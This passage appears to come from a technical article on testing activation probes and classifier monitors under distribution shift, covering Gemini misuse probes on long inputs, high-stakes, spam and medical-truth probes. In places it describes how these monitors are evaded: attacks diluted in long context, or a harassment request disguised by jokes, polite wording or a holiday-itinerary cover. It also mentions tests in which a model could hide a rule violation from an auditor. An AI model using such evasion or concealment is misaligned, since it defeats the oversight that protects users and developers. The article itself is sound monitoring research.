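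The case for mixing comes from comparing two probes that were trained only on short inputs. One used attention pooling, which averages over tokens and gives relevant ones more influence. The other used MultiMax, a form of maximum pooling that adds up the highest token value from each of several sets of weights, or heads. The version shown here had 20 heads.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary requests flagged |
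|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 0.3% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 1.12% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 0.6% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.58% | 0.3% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The attention probe and the MultiMax probe are almost equally good on short attacks. On long inputs, the attention probe misses attacks, while the MultiMax probe flags nearly everything. Real long traffic contains few attacks, so testing on it alone would have made the attention probe look perfect. Testing only on synthetic long attacks would have made the MultiMax probe look perfect, because its false positives would not have shown up.

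Simple arithmetic shows how attention pooling can fail. With a single head, the score is

f(S) = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it, q·yⱼ rates the token's relevance and v·yⱼ is its value. Take an attack of 50 tokens, each with a relevance of 5 and a value of 5, surrounded by harmless tokens with a relevance of 0 and a value of −1. Since e⁵ is about 148, each attack token counts as much as 148 harmless ones. In an input of 500 tokens, the attack has 94% of the total weight and the score is about 4.7. In an input of 900,000 tokens its share is below 1%, and the score is −0.95, nearly the same as if the attack were not there.

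Maximum pooling has the reverse problem, because it raises more false alarms on longer inputs. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores high enough to raise a flag, and tokens vary independently. A request of 500 tokens then has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, while an input of 900,000 tokens has a chance of about 59%. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax by saying that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe's problem was missed attacks, and MultiMax's was false alarms.

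Their selected probe is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. Each average covers only ten tokens, so the rest of a long input can't dilute it, and a stray token has to outweigh its neighbours to cause a false alarm. In a related comparison that supports this explanation, a 20-head probe trained with these ten-token averages flagged 1.0% of long ordinary requests when it also used them at test time, and 6.53% when it used plain maxima instead.

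Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well on those inputs as redesigning the pooling. The difference between missing 3.03% and 1.34% of long attacks is about four attacks. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of inputs with up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's chips and the software had to keep moving them in and out. On these results, the cheaper design is the sensible choice, though the extra expense might be worthwhile for a developer with Google's traffic if a different test showed a clearer advantage.

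Some of the drop in performance on long inputs may occur because the threshold no longer suits the scores, rather than because the scores rank attacks above harmless inputs less reliably. Error rates at a single threshold aren't enough to distinguish these two causes.

### Dilution or length?

The long test sets of Kramár and colleagues increase the length of the input and reduce the attack's share of it at the same time. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) has better controls. It tests 15 guardrails, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Guardrails read the text itself, not another model's activations, so the experiment is evidence about the shift but not direct evidence about probes.

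Chen and colleagues took labelled passages from 17 existing safety benchmarks and surrounded them with Wikipedia text that some of the guardrails being tested had classified as harmless. They varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Over that range, the share of unsafe inputs that the guardrails detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe inputs they accepted fell by only 1.3.

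To separate dilution from length, they made a second set padded with copies of the unsafe passage itself, so the input grew but the unsafe share did not shrink. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5% on this set, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler. Most of the drop with harmless filler therefore came from dilution, although length, or something that goes with it, also had an effect. Fifty copies of an unsafe passage are a strange input, however, and that may account for some of the 18-point fall.

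The choice of filler text also affects detection. When Chen and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with other text and tested six of the guardrails, detection fell by 41.3 points with real chat conversations, 34.7 with computer code and 33.0 with Chinese text. The Gemini test used only code, which is reasonable for a probe that monitors programmers, but the selected probe's 3.03% may not hold when someone hides a request in a long chat or a stack of legal documents.

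A tester with a modest budget could borrow both ideas by putting the same harmful request into inputs of, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, using two or three kinds of filler that real users send. The tester could also include a control with the filler but no harmful request. If the probe flags the filler on its own, its flag on the complete input is no evidence that it detected the request.

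### What the Gemini design leaves untested

The validation set contained ordinary short requests and short attacks, but no conversations, long inputs or harmless security requests. The weight of 2 for false alarms on security requests therefore did not affect any threshold, only the researchers' final totals.

This narrowness also affected the choice of probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. For the attention probe, the kept version had a weighted test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 had 1.8%. For a linear probe with a moving average, choosing by validation error gave 8.6%, slightly worse than the median version's 8.4%. The best version's result is always partly luck, so a better validation set would not have closed the whole gap. Still, the researchers suspect that a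 broader mix of validation data would have led to better choices.

A designer can broaden the validation set and still keep a final test by splitting each shift into milder and more extreme cases. For example, the designer could use inputs of 50,000 tokens to help set the threshold and reserve inputs of a million tokens for the final test. This is a weaker test of how the predictor handles unexpected shifts, because the threshold was set using milder versions of the same shifts, but it is probably closer to how a careful developer would work.

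Parts of the final test also influenced the design. Kramár and colleagues selected their probe after comparing the candidates on the test data. They had also searched through about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Scores on some long inputs guided this search, so although the probes it found were never trained on long inputs, their results on long inputs are not a clean test of an unseen shift. Kramár and colleagues point to good results with another model and other datasets as evidence that this did little harm. However, those datasets test ordinary classification, so they cannot show whether the search had fitted the probe designs to long inputs in particular.

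None of this undermines the main finding, because selection can't plausibly explain the difference between missing 88% of long attacks and missing 3%. But selection does matter for the ranking of the best probes, which were nearly tied. In simulated repeats of the whole procedure, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time.

The test sets also leave out an important combination, long harmless security requests. The long harmless inputs were ordinary coding requests, and the harmless security requests were all short or spread over a conversation. Giving Gemini an entire codebase and asking it to find the vulnerabilities is a good use of a long input, and a false alarm seems most likely on this kind of request. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of short harmless security requests and 1.23% of long ordinary ones, but we can't predict from either figure how often it would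 flag long harmless security requests.

The conversations are the weakest part of the test. The selected probe missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks and flagged 11.48% of the harmless security conversations, both much worse than its results on long inputs. The second percentage is consistent with seven flags among 61 conversations, so a few different examples could have changed it considerably. All the conversations were synthetic, so both figures also depend on how closely they resemble the way real attackers approach a request. A sample of real conversations, even a small one, would be the most useful addition to this test set.

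## Collecting and labelling real-world test data

Kramár and colleagues could take ordinary requests from Google's traffic. Most testers don't have access to such traffic, so they look for public datasets collected for another purpose and label them for the property the probe should detect. The choice of dataset, the labels and the selection of items to keep can each make a probe look better or worse than it is.

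McKenzie and colleagues describe all these steps in their study of high-stakes conversations, where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o, and tested the probes on six outside datasets.

### Datasets made for another purpose

| Test set | Contents | Test items |
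|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations between people and a chatbot, involving harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' medical reports | 604 |
| Mental Health | Statements from social media | 540 |
| MTS-Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

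McKenzie and colleagues class ToolACE as synthetic and the other five datasets as natural, but the conversations in MTS-Dialog are simulated. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Empirical Study of Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Encounters* that eight annotators with medical training wrote them from clinical notes, to avoid publishing private consultations. The researchers mixed 52 of these conversations with 52 transcripts of real ones and asked a medical expert to tell them apart. The expert recognised 47 of the simulated conversations, but also mistook 22 of the real ones for simulated. The real transcripts contained nearly three times as many hesitations and false starts as the simulated ones.

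The clinical notes came from the same website as the MT Samples reports, so the two medical sets are not independent. A report in one may describe the same patient as a conversation in the other.

According to Baselight's *Unlocking Mental Health Patterns through Statements*, the mental health set merges nine earlier datasets, including Reddit posts about depression, tweets about suicide and conversations for training chatbots. Merging is risky when each source supplies mostly one label, because a predictor can then infer the label by recognising the source.

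None of the six sets is a sample of ordinary requests to an assistant, so they can't show how many false alarms the probe would raise in a product.

A tester also has to put each dataset into the format that the monitored model receives. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reuses the high-stakes training data and reports that 53% of the tokens in a training example were template text, such as end-of-turn markers. This text was identical in both classes and diluted the signal, so the paper excluded it. If the test data use a different template from the training data, the probe's score may drop because of the template rather than the conversation.

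### Labelling, filtering and balancing

McKenzie and colleagues drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 items from each dataset. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each item and its own confidence from 1 to 10, and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled items with stakes scores of 1–3 as low-stakes and those with scores of 8–10 as high-stakes. They discarded everything in between, along with items on which GPT-4o had low confidence. They then dropped items from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size.

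These steps can remove most of a dataset. McKenzie and colleagues' development set contains 274 of the 1,601 MTS-Dialog conversations outside the original test set, although balancing and any initial sampling account for part of the reduction. Their paper gives the confidence cut-off as 6 in one appendix and 8 in another. Publishing the discarded items with their scores would show how many the filter removed and which cut-off was used, and would let others try a different filter.

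Removing conversations with middling scores makes the test easier than deployment, where the probe has to score them too. Suppose 30% of each class is borderline, and a probe scores every clear positive high, every clear negative low, and the borderline cases of both classes at random in between. It separates the classes perfectly on the filtered test. On the unfiltered data, it orders at random only the positive-negative pairs in which both items are borderline. These are 9% of all such pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.955. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate falls from 100% to 71%, because the threshold has to be above nearly all the borderline conversations.

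Some borderline conversations have no right label, so it is reasonable to leave them out of an AUROC. It is still better to keep them as a separate group and report how many of them the probe flags, because an operator will have to deal with those flags too.

Balancing a dataset hides how rare positives are, and it can also discard negatives needed to measure the false positive rate. MTS-Dialog ended up with 43 low-stakes conversations, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.3%. To keep the rate below 1%, the threshold has to be above the scores of all 43, so the true positive rate depends on the highest-scoring one. The same measurement is far more stable on HH-RLHF, which has 1,492 low-stakes conversations.

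### Whose judgement the labels record

GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the same prompt was used to have it rate them and label the test sets. If GPT-4o overrates the stakes of any message that mentions a hospital, the probe will learn that error from the training data. The test labels will contain the same error, so the test will count the probe's mistake as a success. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's particular interpretation of high stakes.

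To check GPT-4o's labels, the study's main contributors rated 20 samples from each dataset, with two people rating every sample. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. Independent human errors could explain the lower figure. If GPT-4o were always right and each person independently made a mistake 13.3% of the time, two people would agree in 0.867² + 0.133², or about 77%, of cases. If the annotators had shared a view of high stakes that differed from GPT-4o's, they should have agreed with each other more often.

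The check is encouraging but small. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts require cultural background knowledge, two people agreed 58% of the time, with a margin of error of 21 points. The annotators were also the researchers who defined the concept, and they apparently rated only conversations that passed the filter, which GPT-4o had labelled with high confidence. A harder test of the labels would have used outside annotators and included some of the discarded conversations.

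McKenzie and colleagues also defend the labels by noting that GPT-4o's stakes ratings correlate with some kinds of deceptive behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. This is weak support, because the correlation was clear in two groups of deception tests but absent in two others and negative in a fifth, in which the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor. There is also little reason to expect a correct measure of stakes to correlate with deception.

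Random labelling errors distort measured performance most at low false positive rates. If 5% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, a probe that ranks every real positive above every real negative has a measured AUROC of 0.95. But 5% of the examples labelled negative are really positives and get high scores. A threshold that flags only 1% of the examples labelled negative therefore lies above 80% of the real positives, and the measured true positive rate is 19%. Before attributing a low true positive rate at such a threshold to the probe, a tester should read the highest-scoring examples labelled negative, which are often few enough to check in an afternoon.

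A second labeller from another developer makes shared mistakes less likely. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* reuses four of the six test sets and adds its own on instruction-following. The new set includes an item only if both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the intended label, and people then verified 30–40% of the samples. However, requiring agreement removes items on which two good judges disagree, and these are probably among the hardest.

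### How far the test sets were from the training data

To show that the test sets really differed from the training data, McKenzie and colleagues measured the length, vocabulary and predictability of the text.

| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic examples | 98.7 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
| Aya Redteaming | 22.8 | 0.82 | 14.98 |
| MT Samples | 784.5 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
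| HH-RLHF | 275.7 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| Mental Health | 169.7 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
| ToolACE | 804.1 | 2.11 | 7.05 |
| MTS-Dialog | 327.9 | 2.50 | 6.03 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how often each token t occurs in two collections of text:

KL = Σₜ P_test(t) × log(P_test(t) / P_train(t))

This measure is zero if token frequencies in the two sets are identical, and it grows when tokens that are common in the test set are rare in the training set. McKenzie and colleagues computed it over the 5,000 most frequent tokens. Perplexity measures how well Llama-3.3-70B predicts the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

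By these measures, every outside dataset is much further from the training data than the held-out synthetic examples are. But the measures are poor guides to how well the probe will do. The probe did well on HH-RLHF and badly on Mental Health, although the two have almost the same KL divergence. Aya Redteaming has the lowest divergence of the six, but the probe's AUROC was lower there (0.90) than on HH-RLHF (0.95). Token frequencies don't capture word order or who is speaking. Perplexity partly reflects length, since a model has little context for predicting a prompt of 20 tokens.

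### What the high-stakes probe achieved

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic examples but averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. The results on synthetic data had given no indication of this drop. McKenzie and colleagues had deliberately varied the language, length, tone and style of the synthetic examples, and probes trained on one variety did about as well on the others.

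At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Labelling errors might lower both figures, but they can't easily explain the gap, because both monitors were scored against the same labels. The gap in AUROC is less certain, because the paper gives the mean for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend using it as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a more compute-intensive monitor.

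The probe did worse than every language-model monitor on the mental health set, which the average doesn't show. McKenzie and colleagues write in one appendix that they don't know why, and in another they suggest noise in the data. They found many false alarms on very short texts such as "What's the schedule?" and on longer posts about depression that discussed ways of coping. Bad labels are an unlikely cause, because people agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% of the items they checked from this set. The short texts may have come from the chatbot conversations in the merged data. The training data contained little like them, since even the "very short" synthetic examples had about 20 words.

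The probe may simply be counting alarming words. In the synthetic data, words such as "crisis" and "safety" were correlated with high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" with low stakes. A classifier using only word counts reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, even though the researchers used such a classifier to remove the worst examples. They therefore trained a text-only baseline on word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts, and tested it on the outside datasets. The probe did far better, so it must have used more than vocabulary.

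The probe still relied too much on some words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 trick cases by hand, one of which asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified this as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of dangerous requests, and so did respectable language, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". Hiding a request for instructions on harassing people behind a request for a Barcelona holiday itinerary also lowered the score. They don't report how many of the cases the probe got wrong.

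### Spending real examples on training

McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled real examples from the target dataset raised the probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Starting from the synthetic data still helped even with 256 real examples. A developer who can label only a few dozen conversations should therefore add them to the synthetic training set rather than replace it.

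The extra examples came from development sets, which only four of the six datasets had. The mental health dataset had none, so it is not known whether 32 examples would have fixed the probe's worst failure. GPT-4o also labelled the extra examples, so some of the gain could come from the probe learning how GPT-4o rates that kind of text.

McKenzie and colleagues also used the development sets to choose their preferred type of probe and the wording of the prompts for the language-model monitors. They kept the development and test items apart, but both came from the same four sources, so those sources had already influenced the design. Mental Health and Aya Redteaming had not, so results on them are the best evidence of how the probe would perform on a new source.

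### From email to text messages

In the high-stakes study, the text changed from synthetic to mostly human-written, and its subject and format changed too. Training on one real source and testing on another avoids the first change. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to recognise spam in the Enron-Spam email collection, then tested them on text messages.

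A designer with very few positive examples can either add many negatives or keep the two classes equal. The table shows the effect of using 1,750 negatives instead of equal classes, averaged over the five best probes.

| Positive training examples | Tested on | Change in AUROC | Change in true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Email | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| 1–10 | Text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
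| 50–150 | Email | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| 50–150 | Text messages | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

A designer who tested only on email would add the negatives, but on text messages, adding them lowers the share of spam caught at a low false positive rate. The differences are small, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call the text-message results inconclusive, but these results are a good reason to compare designs on a second real source before choosing one.

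The reason may be that extra negatives teach the probe more about office mail at one company than about legitimate messages in general. TU Wien's *Spam Mails Dataset* (2025) describes the legitimate messages as coming mainly from the inboxes of six employees of Enron, an American energy company, while the spam came from other collections.

The text messages have a similar flaw. They probably come from the collection described in UC Irvine ML Repository's *SMS Spam Collection*, where 425 of the 747 spam messages are from a British complaints forum and 3,375 of the 4,827 legitimate ones are from volunteers in Singapore, mostly students. A probe trained and tested within this collection could do well by distinguishing British advertising from Singaporean chat. Training on Enron and testing on text messages is a better test than using either collection alone, because the accidental clues differ,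 and the writing habits of Enron's staff are little help in classifying messages between students.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked Gemma whether each message was spam and kept only the messages it classified correctly, so that they could attribute any remaining errors to the probe rather than to gaps in the model's knowledge. This suits their research question, but a deployed monitor would also receive messages that the model misclassifies. Results on the filtered set are therefore likely to be better than results in use.

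Some messages are hard to label even when everyone agrees on the facts. In a copy of the Enron data on Hugging Face, an employee forwards a complete scam letter and asks how to block such mail. The label "legitimate" is right for the message, but if a probe averages over all the tokens, its input will come mostly from the scammer's words. The labelling instructions should specify whether the label applies to the sender's purpose or to the text.

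### A checklist before the test

- Search for exact and near copies before dividing the data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty* also keeps conversations with the same opening message out of opposite sides of its split. Datasets with a common source, such as the two medical ones, need a search across both.

- Look for known errors in public data, and record which version you used. SpamAssassin, an anti-spam project, was still correcting its email collection years after release. Its maintainers removed quite a few duplicates and, in 2005, a legitimate message listed as spam.

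- Divide by person or by date if the data allow it. Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006), in *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, preserved the order in which the Enron-Spam messages arrived, so a tester can train on earlier mail and test on later mail. A random split discards this advantage.

- Find out what the writers agreed to. The Singaporean volunteers knew that their messages would become public. Enron's staff had no such choice, because a US regulator published their mail during an investigation. According to EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset*, the distributors later deleted some messages at the request of affected employees. Anyone who holds an older copy should delete those messages too, together with any activations computed from them.

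- Remove personal data in the same way from both classes. If a placeholder replaces names in the negatives but not in the positives, the placeholder becomes a shortcut.

- Work out the sample size from the claim. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 negatives, and measuring a true positive rate of 43% to within three points takes about 1,050 positives. Of the six high-stakes test sets, only HH-RLHF is about that large. Many messages from a few people count for less than the formula assumes, so thousands of emails from six inboxes are still weak evidence about a seventh.

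## Generating data in which one thing changes at a time

When Tyagi and Heimersheim moved their spam probes from email to text messages, several properties of the messages changed at once. In a controlled shift, the tester changes one named property of each item and holds the rest as fixed as possible.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) does this for probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. Most medical test questions are in formal prose, but patients and doctors write quite differently, so the paper examines how much of its performance a probe keeps when the style changes.

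### The procedure

1. **Start from real items.** Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question already had one correct answer and three wrong ones.

2. **Change one property and keep the meaning.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question and answer in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. It rewrote even the textbook versions, although the originals were already formal. Comparing original questions with rewritten ones would have changed the author as well as the style.

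3. **Make a positive and a negative version.** Every question appears in every style twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. That makes 500 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 items. Each topic and each style has as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe gains nothing by recognising either.

4. **Keep all versions of an item on one side of the split.** The probe learned from the textbook versions of 400 questions, and the test used the other 100 in all four styles. An earlier analysis had tested the restyled versions of all 500 questions, including the 400 that the probe had seen in textbook style. The average drop in AUROC then appeared to be 0.053 instead of 0.095.

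5. **Check the rewrites.** Two language models from other developers judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning of the original, and whether right answers stayed right and wrong ones wrong.

The two versions in step 3 form a matched pair. The strictest kind is a minimal pair, in which a single word differs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels their shared topic and wording, leaving mostly the difference between true and false.

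Pairs of longer answers can't be matched as closely, but they still help to explain errors. On one question about p-values, the probe in the medical study scored the wrong answer 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003, so no threshold could have classified both correctly.

### How a rewrite can spoil the test

Language models tend to correct mistakes, including deliberate ones. Mishra and colleagues found that their generator silently corrected wrong answers unless the prompt included an example in which a wrong answer stayed wrong. The corrected answers would still have been labeled "wrong". The judges also had to reject any rewrite that added a hedge, such as advice to ask a doctor, because if the generator hedged mainly on wrong answers, the probe could easily use the hedging to identify them.

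Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows that a small unintended difference in generated data can change results substantially. The study trained probes to recognise when someone is testing a model, using exam questions and ordinary chat prompts. Devbunova matched the two sets for length because the exam questions were typically more than twice as long. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat prompts as exam questions, a probe wrongly classified 94.5% of them as tests. A formal academic tone without the exam layout caused almost no errors, so the layout was the cause. But some of the first rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek had filled in, which made the probe look better than it was. Until Devbunova removed these, the error rate on multiple-choice rewrites was only 55–70%.

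A paraphrase can also change how certain a statement sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models paraphrased scientific findings, and 37.5–64% of the results expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In medical text, one Claude 4.5 model raised it in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. For a probe that predicts truth, turning "may cause" into "causes" can change the correct label. Repeated paraphrasing can make these changes more common, which is a good reason to make every version from the original item rather than from an earlier rewrite.

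Software can do some of the checking. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares the numbers in each paraphrased maths problem with those in the original, and redoes the paraphrase until the numbers match. The same check would catch a changed dosage or age. Missing and invented facts are harder to find. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) looks for them by listing the medical concepts in each note before and after rephrasing.

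### What each change cost

Mishra and colleagues trained linear probes on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each prompt, they gave the model a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was medically correct. The table shows one question in all four styles, with the probes' mean AUROC on the 100 test questions.

| Style | Example | Mean AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
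| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.780 | – |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 | −0.052 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 | −0.084 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 | −0.149 |

The average change over the three new styles is −0.095. The decrease is larger for styles that are less predictable to a language model, though four styles are too few to establish a rule.

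To measure the effect of medical specialty, the researchers trained probes on textbook-style questions from seven of 15 specialties and tested them on the other eight. Over five random divisions, the AUROC changed by −0.031 on average, but the change in individual divisions ranged from −0.120 to +0.058. This comparison has no matched pairs, because a question about kidneys has no counterpart about joints, and random division only roughly evens out differences in difficulty.

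AUROC fell most on questions from other exams. It dropped by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, a set of medical questions from a general benchmark, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction is largely robust to style and specialty but partly tied to the dataset. Other probes may be less robust to style. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced deception probes to chance.

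Two checks support the style result. The first repeated the experiment on 100 of the questions with Gemini 3 Flash as the generator. The mean change across the four models was −0.079, similar to the mean with Claude, but for Llama-3-8B the change was −0.012 with Gemini and −0.104 with Claude. This large difference may be due to chance, since the Gemini version had only 20 test questions.

The second check removed test questions whose wrong answers had been rewritten badly. Of the two judges, GPT-5 Nano rejected 120 of 300 wrong-answer rewrites at the stricter cut-off, and Grok 4.3 rejected one. Removing the rejected questions changed the average drop by at most 0.0023, whichever judge and cut-off were used. Bad rewrites of this kind therefore don't explain the drop, but the judges' counts differ too much to give a good estimate of how many rewrites were bad.

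### The choice of layer

The researchers fitted a separate probe at every second layer. For each style, they reported the layer whose probe did best on that style's own test questions. To do this, a developer would need labelled examples of every style that users will write in, and might as well train the probe on those examples.

Mishra and colleagues also report a drop of 0.080 when the tester must use one layer for all four styles and chooses the one with the best average across them. The drop is 0.160 when the tester chooses the layer using only textbook questions. The second method is the realistic one for a developer who has only textbook data and doesn't know what users will write.

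It is also the fairer figure to compare with the exam results, because the researchers fixed the layer on textbook questions before testing the probe on other exams. When the layer is fixed this way in both comparisons, the change of style lowers the probe's performance by 0.160, which is more than the drop on MMLU-medical (0.12) and about three quarters of the drop on MedMCQA. The paper's claim that a new exam can cause twice the drop of a new style depends on using the more generous rule for choosing the layer in the style comparison.

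A control in the same study shows how much picking the best layer on the test set can inflate a score. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels should score at chance, and averaged over all layers they scored 0.488. With the best layer chosen for each model and style, they averaged about 0.56. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

The measured benefit of training on mixed styles also depends on the layer. At the layer that worked best for textbook questions, a probe trained on all four styles scored 0.061 higher on the three non-textbook styles than a probe trained on textbook alone, and at most 0.033 lower on textbook. When each probe could use its best layer for each style, the gain fell to about 0.033. With layers chosen this way, a probe trained on the patient style alone did nearly as well across all four styles as the mixture, scoring 0.728 against 0.729.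 A developer who expects messages from patients could reasonably start with that one style.

### Why did the probe fail on MedMCQA?

Mishra and colleagues answer this question by elimination. They argue that a new exam alone can't explain the whole drop, because MMLU-medical caused a much smaller one. They also rule out question format. They had Claude turn 100 terse MedMCQA questions into longer patient cases like those in MedQA, with the answers copied word for word, and the AUROC was 0.559, against 0.561 for the original collection. The drops for style and specialty also add up to less than 0.21. They therefore suspect the way MedMCQA's items are written, especially the wrong answers.

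The elimination leaves out one difference, which is that Claude had rewritten all the questions and answers in the probe's training data, while the MMLU-medical and MedMCQA items kept their original wording. Comparing results from different parts of the paper suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten MedQA | Rewritten MedQA | 0.78 |
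| Rewritten MedQA | MedMCQA, questions and answers rewritten | 0.73 |
| Rewritten MedQA | MMLU-medical, original | 0.65 |
| Original MedQA | Original MedQA | 0.65 |
| Rewritten MedQA | MedMCQA, only questions rewritten | 0.56 |
| Rewritten MedQA | MedMCQA, original | 0.56 |

Most of the drop on MedMCQA disappeared once Claude had rewritten the answers as well as the questions. A probe trained and tested on the original MedQA text did no better than the main probe did on MMLU-medical. The whole drop on MMLU-medical might therefore come from the lack of Claude's rewriting rather than from the change of exam. The score on MedMCQA is still about 0.09 lower after the rewriting, so its wrong answers may really be harder.

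One likely reason is that Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten questions, close to the probe's score, but only 0.52 on original MedQA and MedMCQA answers. Mishra and colleagues say that none of their comparisons depends on this difference in length because the same procedure produced all the inputs. That is true for the style and specialty comparisons, but not for the exams, whose items Claude had not changed. Even the style comparison could be affected if the difference in length is smaller in some styles than in others.

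Testing the main probe on the original MedQA answers would help show whether the exam lowered its score on MMLU-medical. If the probe scored about 0.65 on MedQA too, the exam could hardly be the cause. The researchers would also need to train and test a probe on original MedMCQA items, because no probe can be expected to do well on a dataset where the activations barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

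Counting words takes minutes, so the tester should do it before recording any activations. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for this word-count baseline on three datasets. Its probes score more than 0.34 higher on all three, so length is not a plausible explanation for their performance. If the margin is small, the tester can ask the generator for answers of equal length or discard pairs whose lengths differ too much.

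### Questions from real patients

The patient-style questions were Claude's imitation of how patients write, so Mishra and colleagues also tested the probe on 84 real, unedited questions that people had posted on Reddit and verified doctors had answered. Claude took one correct claim from each doctor's reply and made a wrong version by negating the claim or swapping a key term, such as a drug or an organ.

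| Model | AUROC on real patients' questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.695 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.680 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.542 |

The two larger models did about as well on the real posts as on Claude's patient and colloquial styles. The smallest came last of the four on the real posts, where its score was within the margin of error of chance. A tester with only the generated questions would have ranked it first on patients' writing, because it scored 0.739 on Claude's patient questions.

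This small test controls for length better than the main experiment does. The right and wrong claims differ by at most two words, and predicting from word count alone scores 0.51. So the results for Qwen and Llama are the study's best evidence that the probe learned something more than length.

They are still weak evidence about real use. With 84 questions, the 95% interval for Qwen runs from 0.646 to 0.750, and the researchers again chose the best layer on the test questions. The questions came from people, but Claude wrote the claims. Some of the probe's most confident errors were on correct statements containing "not", such as one saying that a drug was unlikely to be the cause of a symptom. A probe that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood will score too well on a test where some wrong claims were made by adding "not". Separate scores for negated claims and swapped terms would show how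 much this raised the probe's score.

### Scores and thresholds

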